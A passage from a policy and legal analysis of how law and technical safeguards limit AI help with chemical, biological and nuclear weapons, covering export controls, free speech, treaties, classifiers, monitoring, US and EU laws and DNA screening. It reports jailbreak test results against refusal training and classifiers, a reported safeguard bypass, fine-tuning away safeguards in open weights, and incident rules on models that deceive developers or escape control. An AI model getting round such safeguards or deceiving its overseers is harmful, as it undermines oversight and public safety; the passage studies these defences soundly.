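The government made a broader claim in the case against *The Progressive*, arguing that it could censor information from public sources once somebody had compiled it. Warren was sympathetic to this argument but did not need to rely on it, because he found that one of the key concepts was not public. He wrote that Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had either asked the right questions or guessed well. He also mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

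Few people had that ability in 1979, and its scarcity protected facts that were technically public. AI makes it much easier to acquire, though perhaps not yet for everyone. The report on the Active Site trial suggests that novices may not have known which questions to ask. But the law exempts public information on the assumption that publishing something changes little if a determined reader could already have found it. That assumption is less safe when AI lets less determined readers find it too.

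A law against dangerous combinations would be difficult to write. Companies can obey it only if they know which combinations it forbids, but a precise public list would be a guide for weapon makers. A vague rule would avoid this problem but would probably discourage much ordinary medical research. The government could give a few companies secret guidance, as the Department of Energy privately advised *The Progressive*, but this would leave out most publishers of open-weight models.

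It also matters who combines the information. If a chatbot assembles the plan in one answer, the company has communicated the combination, but if a user splits the questions among three chatbots and assembles the answers himself, no company ever has the plan. Export controls don't cover those answers, because each one repeats public information. Prosecutors can still charge the user with attempting to make a weapon or, in Britain, with collecting information useful to a terrorist. British judges have held that such information must by its nature call for an explanation, so a street map would not count even if a terrorist needed one.

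### Are model weights controlled technology?

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The first attempt to control the weights themselves was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the largest models to most of the world. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their weights were already public.

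The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. So no one learned whether such a control would work. It would have been a blunt way to keep weapons knowledge from spreading, because it was based on the amount of computing used to train a model and not on what the model could do. A small biological design tool trained on pathogen data with a fraction of the threshold amount would have needed no licence.

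On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order came by letter at 5.21 pm, with no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

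The government's concern was hacking, not weapons of mass destruction. Someone had reported a way around the safeguards that limited the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had exposed only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set by statute.

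The order's legal basis was shaky. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That rule covers only particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreigners.

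Commerce also treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only model weights. Controlled technology must be necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and Commerce did not name one in its letter. A model built to design listed toxins would fit that definition far better than a general chatbot.

The order was also new in treating use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer abroad sends a question to a server in the United States, the model's weights stay in the United States. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce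 lacks it. Even if using the model is not an export, an answer containing controlled technology could be one.

On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the order's restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export control, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal probably leaves a court little to decide.

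The order stopped access within hours because one company ran the models on its own servers and could turn them off. No one could cut off access to the ideas in the hydrogen bomb article once other people had worked them out. The order also cut off every lawful user. Such an order could not stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

Export control may not cover the release of open weights. A developer that posts its weights on a public website can argue that they are published and therefore exempt. American rules make exceptions to that exemption for some encryption software and for files that a machine can read to produce a gun, which remain controlled after publication. The gun exception is the more useful precedent because it depends on the file doing the work for its user. The government could write a similar exception for models that can design biological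 weapons, though free speech law would limit its scope.

### Free speech

In the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, the First Amendment is the strongest legal obstacle to controlling information. It protects most strongly against prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but allowed few other exceptions. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam.

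Warren put the hydrogen bomb article in the same category as troopship movements. He said the Pentagon Papers case was different because the documents were historical, the government had not shown real harm, and no specific statute was at issue. He added that the public could debate nuclear secrecy without the technical details. That last argument would apply to a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent, since nobody needs them to discuss chemical weapons. It is much weaker for dual-use biology, because vaccine researchers need the technical details.

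Punishing someone after the fact is easier to justify, especially if the law requires intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help murderers. Section 842(p), the federal ban on distributing weapons information, is probably constitutional for the same reason.

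In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of strong encryption software. Supporters of one such program, PGP, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. By then the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

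Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection, because people don't read their billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. The status of chatbot answers is less clear, because they look like speech but no human chose the words. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. American courts also recognise a right to receive information, so users could object to a government ban on answers even if the company has no right to speak through its chatbot.

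The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not limit a company's own filters, but it would apply if Congress required them. According to Mediafax, no federal law restricts what AI companies may answer about making weapons, so courts have had no such law to review. A law requiring companies to refuse a narrow class of instructions would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, while a law against discussing dangerous pathogens would not.

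European law gives governments more room to restrict information. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information but allows restrictions that a democratic society needs for national security or to prevent crime.

### The right to scientific exchange

The weapons treaties also protect the exchange of knowledge. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives the parties a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. The parties must carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with diplomats and other specialists, traces the clause to a Soviet-bloc draft of 1971 that borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause gave states that had never wanted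 biological weapons a reason to join.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede trade or the development of chemical knowledge for peaceful purposes.

These clauses can conflict with the duty not to help weapon makers. Sharing a file on toxin production may be an exchange that Article X of the BWC encourages or a step towards a transfer that Article III forbids, depending on how the recipient intends to use it. Neither treaty specifies who decides. In practice the exporting state does, which has caused a dispute lasting decades.

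Many developing countries regard the Australia Group as a club of rich suppliers that discriminates against them. In the 1990s, when BWC parties were negotiating a protocol to strengthen the treaty, some, including China, wanted to abolish all restrictions on transfers between parties. Others wanted a body that could hear complaints from countries refused an export licence. The negotiations failed, and export control was among the most divisive subjects. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela still argue that American sanctions and embargoes break Article X by keeping out medical supplies and biological materials.

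The supplier states answer that they do not block transfers for legitimate purposes and that the treaties require controls. The European Union (2021) makes the second point in the preamble to its regulation, citing both conventions. Australia (2026) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in March that the group's lists strike the right balance between preventing proliferation and enabling trade. Suppliers have the better legal argument when they refuse a licence on evidence of a weapons programme, because the right of exchange covers only peaceful purposes. Their argument is weaker when they refuse solely because of the customer's nationality.

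AI models will probably become part of this dispute. A model that helps design vaccines is clearly relevant to the peaceful use of biology, and companies in two countries own most of the leading models. If the United States barred foreigners from such a model, a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi could argue that Kenya joined the BWC partly to get access to this kind of knowledge. The United States could reply that Article X promises cooperation between states and does not entitle anyone to a particular company's product. That reply is probably correct for a single product, but it would be harder to defend if every leading model were closed to researchers from poorer countries, whatever their work.

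## What controls on AI systems work, and which does the law require?

The control with the best measured results is a filter that screens questions and answers, and it works only while the company runs the model on its own servers. No law in force in December 2026 specifically requires a company to install one. The binding laws, in the European Union and California, require the largest developers to assess and plan for the risk that their models will help someone make a weapon, but they mostly let the companies choose the methods.

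### What the model learns

Before training a language model, developers can run an automated filter over the training text to remove documents that would help a weapon maker, so that the model does not learn from them. Anthropic tried this with CBRN material and reported in August 2025 that filtering cut the model's advantage over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge. The model did about as well as before on other subjects.

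*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, got a stronger result by filtering biology text in the training data more strictly. Their models did little better than chance on questions related to biological threats, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information given to them, so a chatbot that searches the web may find some of what its developers took out.

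The main drawback of excluding dangerous data from training is that the same knowledge is also useful in medicine. The Arc Institute, a research centre in California, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a biological design tool it released in 2025. Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses, as intended, so it is also a poor tool for designing vaccines against them.

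After this first stage, developers train the model to respond to people, rewarding it for declining dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. This training makes the model unlikely to reveal dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. Flat refusals work poorly for dual-use questions, so with GPT-5 in 2025 OpenAI began rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. A student who asks what nerve agents do to the body can then get the textbook explanation but no help making the agents.

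Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but it is weak on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a Claude model with 10,000 automatically generated prompts designed to defeat its refusal training, and 86% of them succeeded.

### Screening questions and answers

The same paper tested classifiers as a remedy. A classifier is a second, smaller AI model that judges whether a conversation falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic wrote a plain-language list of what was and was not acceptable, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's question, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

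With the classifiers switched on, the success rate of the test prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers used about 24% more computing and raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four of 339 participants got past every stage within days. Such safeguards can fail, but they make misuse slower and less reliable.

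Anthropic has since made the screening cheaper. A version it described in January 2026 runs a quick check on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough classifier. This added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

At that rate, a service with the 2.5 billion daily requests reported for ChatGPT would refuse 1.25 million a day. The refusals would also fall unevenly. If biologists sent 1% of the requests and received nearly all of the refusals, they would have about one question in 20 refused. Refusals are probably more common now, because Anthropic restricted a much wider range of dual-use biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 later in 2026. The company said in September 2025 that it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers, but the wider restrictions have presumably undone some of that improvement.

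Classifiers also depend on what a conversation looks like. A stricter filter than Anthropic's would have blocked the grant application on viruses related to smallpox that got through, but it would also have blocked a good deal of legitimate vaccine research.

### Checking and watching users

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, so companies also look at who is asking. Under tiered access, the public gets a model with strict filters, and researchers who prove their identity and institution get looser filters. OpenAI set up a special access programme for vetted life scientists in 2025, and Anthropic lets approved customers in biology apply for exemptions.

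Neither company has published figures on how well its vetting works. Vetting is easiest for a scientist at a well-known university, and harder for a small company or a laboratory in a country unfamiliar to the company's staff. It would also do little against a state that gives its scientists genuine credentials. Nobody would take on the job of deciding which researchers could see the bird flu papers. AI companies now make that kind of decision about sensitive answers, and they have no public standard for whom to admit.

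Companies monitor each user's conversations for patterns that no single answer would reveal. Software flags and summarises suspicious activity, staff review it, and the company may close the account. Anthropic's five cases of state-linked scientists came from records of this monitoring. Monitoring does not stop the first dangerous answer, and it does not cover conversations that the company has agreed not to store, as some business customers require.

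The greatest difficulty with monitoring is that so few users want a weapon that even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 want a weapon, and that a monitor catches 95% of the 1,000 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It will flag 950 people who want a weapon and about 100,000 who don't, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. Staff can narrow the list by reading the conversations, but this intrudes on many people's privacy. With so many false flags, a company might hesitate to send every one to the police.

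A user blocked by one company can try another, as one platform did when it rerouted questions that Claude had refused. Sen. Banks's office (2026) announced a bill in July that would allow AI developers to work together against CBRN threats and other security risks. Without such a law, rivals may worry that sharing information about customers would violate competition or privacy law.

### Testing a model for nuclear secrets

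To find out whether a model can help design a warhead, testers have to ask it questions and recognise correct answers. Under the Atomic Energy Act, those answers may be Restricted Data, which ordinary AI company employees are not allowed to see. A company therefore could not write or mark a full test.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's warheads. From April 2024, NNSA specialists with security clearances tested a Claude model inside a Top Secret computer system. The results stayed classified, but the NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from legitimate ones about reactors, medicine or arms control. The list was safe enough for Anthropic's staff to use, and they built a classifier from it.

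Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught about 95% of the weapons questions in a test of some 300 artificial prompts, with no false alarms. In real use, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, which many people were discussing because of events in the Middle East. A further review step cleared those conversations.

The arrangement lets a company block secrets that its staff do not know. But outsiders have to trust both partners, because nobody without a clearance can check whether the list is complete. The arrangement also requires a government with nuclear weapons that is willing to help. The NNSA would be very unlikely to help a Chinese developer in this way, and China's own weapons laboratories would have to decide whether to do so.

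### Once the weights are public

Controls that run on the company's servers, including classifiers, identity checks and monitoring, do not apply when somebody runs a downloaded copy of the model. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the new owner can weaken it by training the model further. The company cannot withdraw the copy or correct a mistake it discovers later.

Several other controls therefore depend on withholding the weights, which also means protecting them from theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, because the files are so large that copying them would take time and attract notice.

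Filtering the training data is the most promising protection for models whose weights are public. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to train the missing knowledge back into their models, the filtered models resisted over ten times as much retraining as models with other protections. These models were small, though, and filtering can be partly undone. Other researchers restored some of the knowledge that Evo 2's developers had left out of its training data.

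A developer can also test for the worst case before release. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology. The copy did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better than existing open models, so the company judged that publishing would add little to the danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, public models can gradually become more capable, because each release becomes the baseline for the next.

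Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. When weights are public, independent researchers can study a model's flaws, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own machines, and laboratories in poorer countries can use the model without a foreign company's permission. These benefits are large for most uses of AI, but they are a much weaker reason to publish a model that would give real help with a weapon, because publication cannot be undone.

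### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. The provider must test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists lowering the barriers to CBRN weapons among these risks. The duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

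A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also set a limit on risk in advance, test their models against it before release and report to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

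EU law comes closest to requiring filters. The AI Act does not mention them, but a company whose tests showed that its model helped people make weapons would have to reduce the risk somehow, and it would struggle to defend releasing the model without a filter. Publishing the weights would not exempt the company, because the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious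 injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 mainly requires companies to follow the frameworks they write themselves, so a developer that promised more than its rivals and fell short would break the law even if a rival complied by following a modest framework. Like the EU's systemic-risk rules, it uses a computing threshold that leaves out most specialised biological design tools.

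Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's model closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois also has a frontier safety law (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. The signatories promise four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases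 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as covering "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". This wording does not name nuclear or radiological weapons, although "like" implies that the list is not exhaustive.

The White House has since set 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors, but the Accord provides no penalty for missing it. A company that broke its commitments might still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead the public about what they do. The Accord says that putting the steps into law "may make sense".

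### Proposals before Congress

Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models, even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest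 problem.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It leaves the checking to independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally backed her revised version. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan's November outline keeps stronger state protections and overrides weaker ones.

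The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts CBRN help as a catastrophic risk only if the assistance "is not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form elsewhere. SB 53 has a similar exclusion. These exclusions plainly cover an encyclopedia's description of a nerve agent. But a chatbot that assembles scattered public facts into a plan, or diagnoses one user's failed experiment, gives help that exists nowhere else in a similar form, so the better reading is that this help counts. A developer could argue the opposite, since every fact in the answer was public.

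The July bill also defined adequate safeguards by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Under this test, a model that was very useful to medicine could lawfully keep some capacity to help a weapon maker. Governments treat dangerous pathogens in research laboratories in roughly the same way, but the benefits of an AI model are much harder to estimate, and its developer has a strong incentive to overestimate them.

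*FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes emergency orders to restrict a model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order. These orders would also be the only federal route for restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would give companies more protection than Anthropic had when an export order shut off its models in June.

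Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only a judge could suspend a model, and only over a risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Starting with biology makes sense because it has the strongest evidence of uplift, but if evidence emerged about chemistry, the law would have to be amended before the government could act on it. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

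| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement on weapons risk | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including CBRN | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Test for CBRN risk against limits set in advance | Only under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
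| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed | Review by independent organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government testing against government standards | Yes |

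### Must a company report a user who seeks a weapon?

None of the AI laws in the table requires a company to tell the authorities that a user is trying to make a weapon. They require companies to report incidents, but they define incidents by what happens to the model or by harm that has already occurred.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, certain thefts of model weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer, but not a user who is only planning to cause harm. In the EU, a serious incident is one that has led to death, serious damage to health or comparable harm.

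The July FRONTIER Act would have kept this approach with a 72-hour deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that three of the Act's four triggers require no harm. Those three cover stolen weights, loss of control and deceptive models, so the ChatGPT user who asked about ricin and mentioned killing their parents would have triggered none of them. Even if the user had killed both parents, two deaths would have been far below the fourth trigger's threshold of 50 casualties.

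American law allows, but does not require, a company to hand over a conversation in an emergency that threatens someone's life. By contrast, Congress requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

Some general laws in Europe may go further. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the police promptly if they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A chatbot company that keeps its users' conversations is arguably a hosting service, because it stores information that users provide, but no court has decided the point. In Britain, section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime for anyone to withhold information that they know or believe could help prevent an act of terrorism, unless they have a reasonable excuse. An employee in London who read a credible plan for a gas attack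 would have to tell the police, though one in San Francisco would not.

The case for a specific duty is that the company may be the only one to see a plan before the attack. The main objection is that monitors flag many innocent people. Limiting the duty to conversations that trained staff have read and judged to be serious attempts would answer much of that objection. But it would also give companies a reason to read fewer conversations, unless the law required a minimum amount of monitoring.

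### Screening DNA orders

Controls outside the AI system could stop some weapon makers. A person with a design for a virus still needs its genetic material, and many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that checks its orders can catch a dangerous one even if the customer used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

Companies that make synthetic DNA began the practice of screening orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and to screening software that private groups developed a few years later. Software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

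Participation in screening was voluntary. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes loses sales to competitors that don't screen. He wants the government to regulate his industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also called for regulation. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies pay for, but they may still be right about its value.

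On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes part of the voluntary system mandatory. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

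To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised. NIST will write the standards and use simulated attacks to test the software and the suppliers. The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the policy replaces, also attached conditions to research funding, but it relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

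A laboratory that commits a violation can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The screening software must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A DNA supplier in the scheme therefore has a reporting duty that no AI company in the United States has, even though both may deal with the same customer at different stages of the same project.

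Biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a start but thought some key wording was still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and covers only one of several ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She would spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which also help against natural epidemics.

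The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, including a lone plotter with no federal grant. Many suppliers will probably screen every customer once they have a screening system, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for one. A later president could also revise the policy, because it is an executive measure.

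Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, with no exception for private buyers. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

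AI also complicates screening, because software that looks for resemblance to a known toxin may miss a protein that an AI tool has redesigned to work the same way with a different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing software had missed many such designs. After they worked with its makers on an update, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to function. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) explains that the 2024 rules were due to switch from screening for resemblance to screening for function on 13 October 2026, but that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed. Three weeks later the new policy replaced those rules and left NIST to define which sequences cause concern.

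Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want published information to be too vague for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through. That last aim is in tension with public accountability, and regulators of AI filters must also decide how much of their test results to release.

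DNA screening does not protect against chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or against ricin, which comes from a plant. The equivalent controls for these weapons are those on scheduled chemicals and nuclear material, which governments set up long before AI.

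## Is a new agreement needed, and could it be checked?

States do not need a new treaty to make it illegal to use AI for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already bans developing them by any method. But nobody checks whether the BWC's parties comply. A new ban aimed at AI would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, since design work on a computer leaves even less for an inspector to find than laboratory work.

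### What inspectors can count

Chemical and nuclear weapons are subject to inspection partly because making them requires things an inspector can count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare governments' declarations with what they find on site. An army that wants chemical weapons needs a plant, a steady supply of ingredients and somewhere to store the product, and it would struggle to hide all of these from an inspector in the right building.

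Nuclear safeguards work by tracking nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check them by taking measurements, sealing containers and installing cameras. If material is missing, the government has to explain where it went. Until the 1990s the inspectors mostly saw only what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly on a site they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, and most states have accepted it. According to Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, states designed the safeguards for rivals as well as friends, which suggests that hostile governments can agree on checks.

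Biological agents are much harder to count, because microbes multiply and the equipment that grows them also makes vaccines. From 1995 to 2001 the parties to the BWC negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that visits would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Supporters replied that visits would at least make cheating riskier. People now make both arguments in the debate about AI.

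### Purchases and other warning signs

A secret weapon maker doesn't file declarations, so the authorities have to rely on other signs, often purchases. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, bought chemicals and equipment through front companies, and a suspicious supplier could have raised the alarm. Customs checks and export licences also depend on someone trying to buy something that such a customer should not need.

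AI can weaken this sign in two ways. A synthesis planner may suggest ingredients that nobody monitors, a gap the OPCW's experts on AI have described. Remotely operated laboratories separate the person who plans an experiment from the organisation that buys the materials.

The OPCW working group describes cloud laboratories, where robots follow customers' instructions, and self-driving laboratories, where software also decides which experiment to run next. The group cites a count by the think tank RAND of 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Most automated laboratories are still in advanced research institutions, but commercial systems are spreading.

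A customer who combined design software with a cloud laboratory might never handle an ingredient or own any equipment. The group concludes that monitoring purchases "may provide only a partial picture" in such cases. The laboratory buys supplies for many customers at once, so its orders show little about any one of them. Investigators have also tended to look for people with the training to make a weapon, but skill becomes a weaker sign as automation reduces how much training a person needs.

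But remote laboratories also create evidence. A cloud laboratory can log every instruction, along with the customer's account and payments, while someone working in a garage leaves no record of each step. The provider can also refuse a job, much as a DNA supplier can refuse an order. The OPCW group is cautious about this advantage because it depends on how each laboratory designs and runs its systems. But a plotter who avoids cloud laboratories to leave no log has to buy equipment and chemicals, and the old warning signs then apply.

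The group wants the OPCW to work with governments on a list of signs that somebody is misusing AI. Its first suggestions include unusual patterns of questions to synthesis software and interest in toxic chemicals without a legitimate context. Many honest toxicologists would also show these signs. The list would help national police, but most of the evidence would be in private companies' records, which the OPCW has no right to see.

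### What the OPCW's experts recommend

The working group had members from 14 countries and worked through 2025. The OPCW published its final report in March 2026. The European Union and the United States funded the work and China hosted one of the meetings, so governments that disagree about much else in AI policy supported it. The report's 16 recommendations cover monitoring AI, outreach, verification, the OPCW's staff, and help for its member states.

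The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The CWC gives the organisation a role in checking chemicals and the places that make them. The OPCW can send inspectors to a chemical plant, but only a government can order a software company to check its customers.

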